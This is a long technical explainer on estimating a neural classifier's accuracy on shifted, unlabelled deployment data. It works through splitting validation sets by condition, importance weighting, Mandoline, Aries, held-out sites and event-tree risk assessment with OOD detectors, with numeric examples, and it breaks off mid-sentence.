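# Estimating a neural network's accuracy on shifted data by splitting validation sets and adding noise

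## What is being estimated, and why a held-out test score misleads

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to a species or a chest X-ray to a diagnosis. The classifiers considered here are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting their internal weights until their predictions fit a set of labelled examples. Developers hold back other labelled examples, the validation set, to measure accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. That score describes accuracy on inputs that resemble the validation set, and accuracy on other inputs can be very different. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort images from camera traps, the fixed cameras ecologists use to monitor wildlife.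 It scored 0.91 on held-out test images from the same source as the training data, but only 0.31 on images from other cameras.

Backgrounds are a large part of the usual explanation for why test scores are higher than accuracy at new locations. A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks repeatedly, and a network can use them as a cue to the species. If images from one camera are in both the training and test data, the cue raises the test score but doesn't help at a new location. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) credits this finding to Beery, Van Horn and Perona, and cites an experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which the accuracy of the best of six networks fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones.

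Those networks belong to an older generation, and the best current models do much better at new sites. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, November 2026) compared four openly available models on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA named the species correctly in 90.1% of images, although it was not trained on any of the three datasets. The other three models scored between 53% and 56%, even though two of them had been trained on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA. (Most of the third model SpeciesNet's errors were answers too vague to count, such as "mammal".) Users therefore have no standard correction to apply to a held-out score. Accuracy also varies by location. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological data, at 546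 camera traps. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. The paper lists predicting where such a model will succeed as an open question.

One way to estimate accuracy on new inputs is to label a sample of them and count the mistakes. But Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that fresh labels are often too slow and expensive to collect, particularly where the data keep changing. Usually there is a labelled validation set of in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data, and a stream of deployment data, the unlabelled inputs that the classifier meets in use. Some or all of the deployment data may be shifted data, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source. The task is to estimate a fixed classifier's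 accuracy on the deployment data, not to improve the classifier.

### Kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and its correct label y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but a fox is still a fox. The paper also lists other causes, including blurred cameras, heavier rain or fog than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads being driven in Britain.

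Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, P(y), while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. The standard example is diagnosis, which motivates *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). More patients have influenza during an influenza season, but because the disease causes the symptoms, each of them looks much like an influenza patient at any other time of year. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a more severe change, in which a class absent from training appears. A validation set has no examples of such a class, so adjusting the class proportions cannot account for it.

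The relation between input and label, P(y | x), can itself change, which most authors call concept shift or concept drift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, whose names vary by region. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives an example of an answer that changed over time: a model trained before 2023, when asked which team Messi plays for, may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. The textbook also describes an extreme case in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat". A classifier's accuracy would drop from 95% to 5%, but the unlabelled pictures would look the same as before. Every accuracy estimate made without labels therefore depends on an assumption about the kind of shift, as Garg and colleagues prove in general form.

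Real deployments usually involve more than one kind of shift. Jeon and colleagues found that both the mix of species and the backgrounds at a single camera trap changed markedly from one interval to the next.

### The identity behind the procedure

Divide the deployment data into an in-distribution part and a shifted part, and let p be the shift rate, the share of the data that is shifted. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on in-distribution data + p × accuracy on shifted data

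This formula follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds under every kind of shift. With the camera-trap figures, overall accuracy is 0.91 − 0.60p, where p is the share of images from unfamiliar cameras. Accuracy is 0.85 if a tenth of the images come from unfamiliar cameras and 0.61 if half do. Anyone who quotes 0.91 for the system in use has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that p is zero.

Both accuracies on the right-hand side are conditional accuracies, meaning the share of correct predictions among examples that meet a given condition. A condition can be any property used to group examples, such as the camera, the hospital, a range of confidence, or a detector's output. The sum has one term for each condition, with its own accuracy and frequency.

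Of the three quantities, only accuracy on in-distribution data can be measured directly from the usual data. Even that accuracy varies from sample to sample. The camera-trap classifier scored 0.87 on its in-distribution validation set and 0.91 on its in-distribution test set. Measuring accuracy on shifted data requires labels for that data, which are normally missing. Measuring the shift rate requires no class labels, but it does require a way to tell which inputs are shifted.

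An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can be used to estimate p, the share of deployment inputs that are shifted. It scores each input, or each batch of inputs, and classifies it as shifted or not. Its true positive rate is the share of shifted inputs it classifies correctly, and its true negative rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it classifies correctly. Suppose both rates are 0.9 and 10% of the deployment data is shifted. The detector then correctly flags 9% of all inputs and wrongly flags another 9%, for a total of 18%, nearly double the true shift rate. The flagged share therefore has to be corrected for the detector's errors before it can be used as an estimate of p.

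### A change in the mix and a change in the inputs

Splitting the validation set and reweighting the parts accounts for a change in the mix of cases. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of deer and 60% of foxes. On a validation set with 80% deer and 20% foxes, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. At a site with 40% deer and 60% foxes, the same per-species accuracies give an overall accuracy of 0.74. This estimate requires the new proportions but no new labels, and it assumes that deer and foxes at the new site are as easy to recognise as before.

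Importance weighting applies the same idea to single examples. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes weighting each labelled example by how common its features are in the new data relative to the old, then computing accuracy on the weighted set. The weights can also come from slices, which are groups that capture the shifts that matter for the model's errors. Using slices avoids estimating densities over every feature.

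All such methods fail when the new data contains inputs that had no chance of appearing in the old data, because, as Dive into Deep Learning notes, those inputs would need infinite weight. For example, if every validation image was taken in daytime, there are no night images to weight more heavily.

Added noise is meant to fill this gap by imitating a change in the inputs themselves. Degrading a labelled image with random speckle, blur or some other corruption gives a labelled example of something the validation set lacked, because the image still shows the same object and so keeps its label. A collection of such copies is a proxy set, and the strength of the noise or corruption is its severity. Whether accuracy on the proxy set matches accuracy on real shifted data has to be tested, and much of the risk in the procedure comes from the possibility that it doesn't.

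The two techniques account for different kinds of shift, and a deployment may need both. For example, a hospital might start admitting older patients in the same month that its scanner starts producing noisier images. Reweighting by age accounts for the older patients, and a proxy set accounts for the noisier images. *Counterfactual Model Testing* covers this combined case and notes that earlier work on performance estimation mostly made strong assumptions about the source of the change. Neither technique helps with concept shift, because both reuse old labels that are no longer correct.

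### What data there is to start from

How much of the identity one can fill in depends on the data at hand.

| Data available | Accuracy on in-distribution data | Accuracy on shifted data | Shift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled validation data only | Direct measurement | Stand-in from a proxy set | Assumption |
| Labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment data | Direct measurement | Stand-in from a proxy set | Estimate from an OOD detector |
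| Both of these, and labelled data from some other shifted source | Direct measurement | Measurement on the other source | Estimate from a detector tested on real shifted data |

Labelled validation data alone gives conditional estimates, such as the approximate accuracy if a fifth of the inputs resemble a particular proxy set. These estimates are useful as a stress test before launch, when there is no deployment data, but they don't predict which conditions will actually occur.

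With unlabelled deployment data, we can estimate the frequencies instead of assuming them, and compare the proxy set with the inputs it is supposed to imitate. Garg and colleagues work with such data.

Labelled data from another shifted source, such as a second hospital when the classifier will be used at a third, show accuracy under a real shift rather than the imitated shift of a proxy set. However, accuracy at the second hospital may differ from accuracy at the third. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use such data where they exist and suggest additive noise where they do not. Garg and colleagues choose not to assume access to such data, partly because a relation between a shift statistic and accuracy that holds for one kind of shift may fail for another.

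### Confidence, calibration and error

Many of the methods use the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. The network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct, so that it gets about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 right. If a classifier were calibrated on its deployment data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, and no other estimate would be needed.

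The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual recipe. Sort the n predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin m, which holds nₘ predictions, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and average the gaps with weights according to bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

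If 600 predictions have average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and another 400 have average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. T is chosen so that the probabilities best fit the validation labels. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. The scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later reported that some newer families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated on in-distribution data.

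Snoek and Nado (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe tests on shifted data, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five intensities. As the intensity rose, accuracy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) rose. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary held-out data often made calibration on the shifted data worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists calibration under shift as a failure mode.

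Researchers mostly judge accuracy estimates by mean absolute error (MAE), the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, averaged over test situations. For example, if the estimates are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45 and the true accuracies are 0.76, 0.66 and 0.40, the errors are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05, and the MAE is 0.05. Computing MAE requires the true accuracies, so published values come from benchmarks for which the researchers already had labels. MAE also doesn't show the largest error or whether the estimates tend to be too high, which is the dangerous direction.

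When Garg and colleagues used plain average confidence to estimate accuracy on naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, temperature scaling on in-distribution data reduced the mean absolute error (MAE) from 18.1 percentage points to 6.0. This was a large improvement, but the remaining error is still too large for many uses.

### The procedure in order

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the labelled validation set. If confidence will serve as a condition, fit the temperature now.
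2. Choose the conditions, split the validation set by them, and record the accuracy and the number of examples in each group.
3. Make proxy sets by adding noise or other corruptions to labelled validation examples at several severities, and measure accuracy on each. Where labelled data from another shifted source exist, measure accuracy on those as well.
4. Run the OOD detector on the in-distribution data and on the proxy or shifted sets to obtain its true negative and true positive rates.
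5. Apply the same grouping and the same detector to the deployment data. Count how often each condition occurs, and correct the detector's count to estimate the shift rate. Without deployment data, assume a range of rates.
6. Multiply each conditional accuracy by the frequency of its condition and add up the products.
7. Compare the result with that of an estimator that works differently and, if at all possible, with a small labelled sample of deployment data.

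## Splitting the validation data by condition

Adjusting a validation score to a new mix of conditions takes four steps.

1. Choose conditions that one can observe in the deployment data as well as in the validation data.
2. Assign every labelled example to exactly one condition.
3. For each condition, compute the share of correct predictions and a confidence interval.
4. Multiply each conditional accuracy by the share of deployment data that meets the condition, and add up the products.

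Suppose a validation set has 900 day images and 100 night images, and the classifier gets 95% of the day images and 60% of the night images right. Overall, it is right on 855 + 60 = 915 of 1,000 images, or 91.5%. If half of the deployment images are taken at night, the estimated accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 77.5%.

| Condition | Images | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval | Validation share | Deployment share |
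|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 855 | 95% | 93.4% to 96.2% | 90% | 50% |
| Night | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50.2% to 69.1% | 10% | 50% |

The usual margin of error for an accuracy a measured on n examples is 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). This gives ±9.6 points for the night images and ±1.4 for the day images. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson score formula, which works better for small groups and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. For example, if a classifier gets all 20 images in a group right, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for this reason, and reports one score of 1.00 with an interval from 0.94 to 1.00.

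The margin for the weighted total is 1.96 × √(Σ qₖ² aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ), where qₖ is the deployment share of condition k. The night images contribute 0.5 × 9.6 = 4.8 points and the day images 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. Independent errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 77.5% ± 4.9 points, or about 73% to 82%. The original 91.5% had a margin of 1.7 points. Nearly all of the added uncertainty comes from the 100 night images, which made up a tenth of the validation set but have half the weight in the new estimate.

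These formulas treat the images as independent. Camera traps often photograph the same animal several times in a row, and the classifier tends to get all of those frames right or all of them wrong, so the formulas underestimate the uncertainty. Resampling whole visits or whole cameras instead of single images gives a more realistic interval.

### When accuracy within a condition changes

The procedure assumes that accuracy within each condition is the same in deployment as in validation. Suppose that 80 of the 100 night images come from dry nights, with 56 correct (70%), and 20 come from rainy nights, with 4 correct (20%). At a wetter site, half of the night images show rain. Night accuracy there is 45% instead of 60%, and overall accuracy is 70% if day accuracy stays the same. The estimate of 77.5% is too high, and the true value lies outside its interval because the interval covers only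 chance variation in the validation sample, not a change in the mix of dry and rainy nights.

Splitting the night images by rain solves the problem if someone recorded the weather, but often nobody did. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for reweighting validation data by rules that the user writes. It calls a property "hidden" if it affects the classifier's performance and changes in frequency between the two datasets, but is missing from the user's groups. The paper proves an upper limit on the resulting error, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the hidden property's frequencies within each condition, averaged over conditions by deployment share. At the wetter site, rain rises from 20% to 50% of night images and dry weather falls from 80% to 50%, a total change of 0.6. Night has a share of 0.5, so the limit is 30 points, while the actual error is 7.5.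 The limit is loose, and computing it requires data on the unrecorded property. However, it implies that a hidden property causes no error if its frequency within each condition stays the same.

Hidden properties can cause large errors in practice. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the second sentence sometimes uses only words from the first, and it fails to follow in only 1.7% of those pairs. HANS, a dataset designed to expose reliance on shared words, consists entirely of such pairs, and the second sentence fails to follow in half of them. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the SNLI validation set and estimated accuracy on the rest of HANS. With word overlap as the only condition, the estimates were off by 16.9 points on average. The error fell to 11.8 when they added a rough rule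 for sentences that don't follow, to 6.9 with rules about sentence structure, and to 5.9 with the classifier's uncertainty. Adding a weight from a program trained to tell the two datasets apart reduced it to 0.6. A practitioner without labels for the new data could not measure these errors, and could stop at word overlap without noticing that other conditions were missing.

### How finely to split

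Finer groups make the assumption more plausible because the mix of images within each group can change less, but they also contain fewer examples, which makes their accuracy estimates less certain. The 20 rainy night images give an accuracy of 20% with an interval from 8% to 42%. Four yes-or-no conditions produce 16 groups, so 1,000 images divided evenly would put about 62 in each, and a group with 80% accuracy would have a margin of ±10 points. Narrowing the night margin to ±5 points would take about 370 night images instead of 100.

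How much the extra split widens the margin on the total depends on the mix of conditions in deployment. If that mix matches the validation mix, the margin doesn't widen, because each group counts as much as it did before. At the wetter site, where a quarter of all images come from rainy nights, the margin is 5.1 points, hardly wider than before the extra split. If every night were rainy, half of the estimate would come from 20 images and the margin would be 8.8 points.

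A split changes the estimate only if accuracy differs between the groups and their shares differ between validation and deployment. A condition that doesn't meet both requirements can be dropped, and small groups with similar accuracy can be merged. Choosing the groups from knowledge of the task is safer than searching through many candidates for large differences in accuracy, since some will look large by chance.

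A compromise is to move the weights only part of the way towards the deployment mix. *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-Population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for training a linear regression on two groups. The best weight for a group lies between its shares of the training and test data, and approaches the test share as the sample grows. Although this result is about training, the same trade-off applies to measuring accuracy. Partial weights reduce random error but introduce systematic error, because the estimate then describes a mix between validation and deployment.

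### Which property to split by

Recorded metadata, such as the camera, hour, hospital or scanner model, is usually the best condition to try first. It does not depend on the network's outputs, so it remains meaningful when the network fails. Its main limitation is that a camera absent from the validation set has no conditional accuracy to reuse. Whether an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags an input can also serve as a condition.

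The predicted class is available for every input, but it is a poor condition under label shift. Suppose the earlier classifier, which recognises 95% of deer and 60% of foxes, mistakes the rest for each other. On 800 deer and 200 foxes, it is right on 760 of its 840 "deer" predictions (90.5%) and 120 of its 160 "fox" predictions (75%). At a site with 400 deer and 600 foxes, 62% of its predictions are "deer", so the procedure estimates the accuracy as 0.62 × 0.905 + 0.38 × 0.75 = 84.6%. The true accuracy is only 74%, because many of the new "deer" predictions are misidentified foxes and just 61% are correct. Under label shift, the appropriate condition is the true class, whose frequency in deployment has to be estimated separately.

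Confidence ranges are just as easy to obtain, and several estimators build on them, but calibration often worsens under shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) extends this objection to all estimates that use only the model's own outputs, because predictions can also agree more under shift even when they are consistently wrong.

### Closeness to the decision boundary: Aries

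*Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposes grouping examples by their distance from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier switches from one class to another. It estimates this distance with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass. If an image gets the same class on nearly every pass, it is probably far from the boundary.

1. Run each labelled and each unlabelled image through the network 50 times with dropout on, and record the share of passes that give the most common class.
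2. Sort the images into 50 buckets by this share, and measure the accuracy of each bucket on the labelled images.
3. Weight the bucket accuracies by the number of new images in each bucket. This gives the bucket estimate.
4. Divide the share of new images with full agreement by the share of labelled images with full agreement, and multiply by the accuracy on the labelled set. This gives the agreement estimate.
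5. Average the two estimates.

Suppose 1,000 labelled images fall into three buckets: 800 with full agreement (97% correct), 150 with moderate agreement (70%) and 50 with low agreement (40%). Their overall accuracy is 90.1%. If 1,000 new images divide into 600, 250 and 150, the bucket estimate is 81.7%. The agreement estimate is 0.6/0.8 × 90.1% = 67.6%, and the average of the two estimates is 74.6%.

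Hu and colleagues tested Aries on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and two trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The new data were test images altered by 13 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur, brightness and Gaussian noise. Across the 52 combinations of network and corruption, the accuracy estimates were off by at most 2.60 points, and the average error was less than one point for each network.

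However, the bucket estimate, which follows the splitting procedure, did much worse. It was too high in 48 of the 52 cases, with an average error of more than 7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, because accuracy within buckets had changed. For one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on images with full agreement fell from 99.57% on the original images to 95.10% on brightened ones. The agreement estimate was too low in 48 cases, and the average of the two estimates was accurate because their errors nearly cancelled. Hu and colleagues give no general reason to expect this under other shifts, and they tested only synthetic corruptions.

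The average error also varied with the number of buckets. It was 2.62 points with 10 buckets, 0.61 with 50, 1.39 with 100 and 1.61 with 150. Hu and colleagues recommend 50 based on the same corrupted images, so the error on a new task may well be larger. The tests with more buckets also used more passes, so the results do not isolate the effect of finer groups.

### User-written rules: Mandoline

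Mandoline is for users who have some idea of what has changed but no clean metadata. The user writes short rules, called slicing functions, that each return yes or no for every example. For classifying the sentiment of reviews, one rule could check for the word "not". Eight rules produce 256 possible combinations, too many to measure separately, so Mandoline fits a simpler model of the weights.

1. Apply all the rules to the labelled and the unlabelled data.
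2. Divide the labelled data into two halves.
3. On one half, fit a weight of the form w = c × exp(δ₁g₁ + … + δₖgₖ), where gᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the answer to rule i. Choose the coefficients δ so that, after weighting, each rule answers yes as often in the labelled half as in the deployment data. If two rules are correlated, add a term for the pair.
4. On the other half, compute the weighted share of correct predictions.

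If a user knows that a rule is unreliable, they can enter its estimated error rates, and the fitting step corrects for them.

Chen and colleagues started with shifts that the rules captured completely. In a test on celebrity photographs, 1% of the validation images but 30% of the test images were blurry, and the only rule was the "blurry" label. For one network, the validation score was off by 1.74 points. Mandoline reduced the error to 0.16, and importance weighting on the image features reduced it to 0.53. In a test on toxic comments, where the mix of identity groups mentioned had changed, the validation score was off by 1.62 points. Importance weighting reduced this error to 0.03 and Mandoline to 0.12. Keyword rules, such as checking for "man" or "male", worked about as well as the human annotations, with an error of 0.10. In both tests, the researchers had created the shift by changing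 the proportions of the groups, so accuracy within each group did not change.

A more realistic test used SNLI as the validation data and MNLI, a more varied dataset of sentence pairs, as the shifted data. The rules used only the predicted class and the spread of the predicted probabilities. Across eight models, Mandoline's estimates were off by 3.6 points on average and 5.9 at most, compared with 6.2 and 15.6 for the unadjusted score. Mandoline therefore removed less than half of the average error, but more than half of the largest error.

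*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) later introduced SEES, a method for shifts in which the class proportions and the inputs change together. Such shifts can violate Mandoline's assumption of covariate shift.

### Importance weighting as the limit of finer groups

Reweighting by group multiplies each labelled example by the deployment share of its group divided by the validation share. In the day and night example, each night image has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each day image 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. As the groups become smaller, the ratio of shares approaches a ratio of probability densities at a single input, w(x) = p_deployment(x)/p_validation(x). This is importance weighting. The estimate is the average of w(x) over the n validation examples, counting only those the classifier gets right:

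estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × [prediction i is correct]

A common way to estimate the weights without knowing the two densities is to train a domain classifier to tell validation inputs from deployment inputs. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input probability c of coming from deployment, the input's weight is c/(1 − c). An input with c = 0.8 has weight 4, and one with c = 0.99 has weight 99.

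The weights become unstable when the domain classifier separates the two sets too well, because a few examples then dominate the estimate. You can check for this by computing the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give roughly the same precision. In the day and night example, the 1,000 images have an effective sample size of 360. If it falls to a few dozen, the interval will be very wide, even if the validation set is large.

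This can happen even if the difference between the sets is irrelevant to the task. Suppose new camera software prints a logo in the corner of every image, and a handful of validation images have it too. The domain classifier then puts nearly all the weight on that handful. Chen and colleagues simulated an irrelevant feature that was present in every deployment example but rare in the validation data. When it was rare enough, importance weighting had a larger error than making no adjustment, while Mandoline, which had no rule for the feature, was off by 0.01. Such accidental differences are more likely when inputs have many features, but the weights can be unstable even with one. If that feature is normally distributed with the same mean in both sets, the variance of the weights is infinite once the feature's variance in deployment is at least double its variance in validation.

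Capping the weights reduces the random error but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead compares the two datasets only in the region they share. It weights each validation example by the domain classifier's probability that the example came from deployment, so no weight can exceed one. The result is more stable, but it describes only the shared region, not the whole deployment.

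Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that when deployment data include inputs the labelled data could not contain, the weighted loss is always lower than the true loss, because the missing cases add nothing to the sum. Their proof concerns training, but an accuracy estimate leaves out the same cases. If the weights are scaled to average one, the estimate measures accuracy only on the covered cases. For example, if the validation data cover 80% of deployment and the weighted accuracy on that part is 90%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%.

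### Changed populations and faulty inputs

Reweighting is valid only if an unusual input in deployment means the same as a similar input in the validation data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tests cases where this condition fails, using a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. If recorded listening falls because people really are listening less, they are more likely to cancel, and giving more weight to inactive users in the labelled data reproduces the change correctly. But recorded listening can also fall because of a failed join, where an error in combining database tables fills in zero for users who are still active. Reweighting then gives more weight to users who really are inactive, although the users with false zeros are no more likely to cancel than before.

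The paper simulated both changes and a mixture of the two. It measured errors in the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that are real with the share of real cancellations that the model finds. It also tested optimal transport, which matches each deployment record to a labelled one and copies the label. This method assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not.

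| Change | Error with no adjustment | Error with reweighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting nearly eliminated the error when the population had changed, but when a join had failed, it was worse than making no adjustment. The recorded values alone are not enough to tell which change has happened. Similarly, a rise in dark camera-trap images may mean that more animals are visiting at night or that the flash is failing. Giving ordinary night images more weight is appropriate only if more animals are visiting at night.

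To correct for this, the paper uses pipeline records, such as whether each join succeeded, to identify the fault and then reproduces it in the labelled data. If 60% of deployment records lack an age, for example, one deletes the age from 60% of the labelled records, fills the gaps as the live system does and runs the model again. Reweighting then uses only features that the fault didn't affect. This combination did better than reweighting alone in most tests. Across twelve public datasets with missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.4 points with no adjustment, 2.6 with reweighting and 1.7 with the combination. For the music service, the figures were 13.5, 4.9 and 3.0.

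The conditions were favourable because the researchers had introduced the faults themselves and, in the main tests, specified them for the method. Even so, in a twelve-week simulation for the music service, the combined estimate missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled since the week before, and neither the reproduced faults nor the reweighting captured the effect of this change.

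### Real shifted data from one's own records

An organisation with data from several sites can measure accuracy under a real shift by holding out all the data from one site, training on the rest and testing on the held-out site. It can also hold out a camera, a scanner or a period of time. The whole group has to stay out of training, since the network could learn the background from even a few of the group's images. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* splits some of its datasets this way by region or source of hospital admission. It splits others by time, training on the earliest 30% to 50% of the record, using the next tenth as labelled reference data and testing on later periods.

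Holding out each of five sites in turn might give accuracies of 82%, 74%, 88%, 61% and 79%. The mean is 76.8%, but the standard deviation is 10 points, so an estimate for a sixth site has a margin of error of at least 20 points. More images from the same five sites would hardly reduce that margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between sites. Each round also tests a slightly different network, trained without the held-out site. Measuring the exact classifier that will be used requires keeping at least one site out of training permanently.

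If the records don't identify sites or dates, an algorithm can divide the labelled data into two parts that are as different as possible. *GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026) describes such an algorithm for images.

1. Run every image through a fixed network trained on other data, and keep its vector of class probabilities.
2. Within each class, divide the images at random in a chosen ratio, such as 30% for development (training and validation) and 70% for testing.
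3. Compute the average vector of each part.
4. Rank the images by how much closer they are to the development average than to the test average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Assign the top 30% to development and the rest to testing.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the divergence between the parts stops growing, which usually takes two or three rounds.

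Dividing each class separately keeps the class proportions equal. The user can make the shift milder by swapping a random share of images between the parts.

Pintelas and Livieris compared these splits with random ones on four tasks. They scored networks by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, the shares of positive and negative cases that a network classifies correctly. On images of skin lesions, they trained 50 networks and chose the one with the best validation score. Its test score was 0.791 with a random split, 0.002 below its validation score, and 0.607 with the dissimilar split, 0.214 below. Choosing from 500 networks instead of 50 increased the gap from 0.214 to 0.248, because a larger search is more likely to find a network that suits the validation set by chance. The final conditional accuracies should therefore come from data that was not used to choose the network.

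The size of the divergence does not reliably predict the loss in performance. Fake-face detection had the largest divergence, 0.545, and a performance gap of 0.234, while plant disease recognition had a divergence of 0.434 and a gap of 0.380. Pintelas and Livieris describe the test part as a proxy for evaluation, not a sample of deployment data. The algorithm separates images by whatever differences the fixed network detects, and images from a new hospital or camera may differ in other ways. A dissimilar split is therefore more useful for stress-testing a network than for estimating its accuracy on shifted data. Testing on a held-out site gives more direct evidence of that accuracy.

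## Combining conditional accuracies with how often each condition occurs

When a condition such as the camera or the hour is recorded, counting gives its frequency in the deployment data. Nobody records whether an input is shifted, so the shift rate must be estimated with an imperfect detector. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues released a method for this case in September 2025 and published it in ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology in 2026.

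The method borrows from probabilistic risk assessment, a technique from aerospace and nuclear engineering. Engineers list the events that could harm a system, estimate how likely each one is, and trace its consequences. They draw these as an event tree, in which each fork represents an event that may or may not happen. The probability on a branch depends on the branches before it, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

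### The base tree and the detector tree

The first level of the base tree separates in-distribution inputs from shifted ones, and the second separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Adding the probabilities of the two paths that end in a correct prediction gives the sum of the two conditional accuracies, each weighted by how often its condition occurs.

Tests before launch provide both accuracies and the detector's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). Only the shift rate p is updated while the system runs, using the detector's outputs on new inputs.

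The detector tree adds a level between these two, for the detector's verdict. Suppose that 30% of inputs are shifted, the TPR is 0.9 and the TNR is 0.8. Suppose also that the camera-trap classifier, with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.31, does somewhat worse on the inputs that the detector flags:

| Input | Verdict | Share of all inputs | Accuracy | Share of all inputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
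| In-distribution | Not flagged | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.526 |
| In-distribution | Flagged | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.111 |
| Shifted | Flagged | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.076 |
| Shifted | Not flagged | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.017 |

The last column adds up to 0.73, the same as in the base tree, so the extra level isn't needed to estimate overall accuracy. It is useful when the detector's verdict triggers an action, such as sending flagged inputs to a person. The classifier then handles only the 59% of inputs that the detector doesn't flag, and it gets 92% of those right. It would have got 45% of the flagged inputs right.

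Estimating four accuracies takes more data than estimating two. If a branch has no validation examples, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues set its probability to zero. With 20 shifted images and a TPR of 0.9, there is a 12% chance that the detector detects all of them, and the tree would then give undetected shifts a probability of zero.

Accuracy among flagged inputs depends on the shift rate, because the shift rate affects what fraction of them are false alarms. Using the verdict alone as the condition can therefore give a wrong estimate when the shift rate changes, even though the flagged share then needs no correction. If half of the labelled data were shifted, the classifier in the table would get 37% of flagged inputs and 90% of unflagged inputs right. Applying those figures to a deployment with 41% of inputs flagged gives an estimated accuracy of 0.68, but the true accuracy is 0.73.

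### Correcting the detector's count

The detector flags a share TPR of the shifted inputs and, by mistake, a share 1 − TNR of the in-distribution inputs. On average, therefore,

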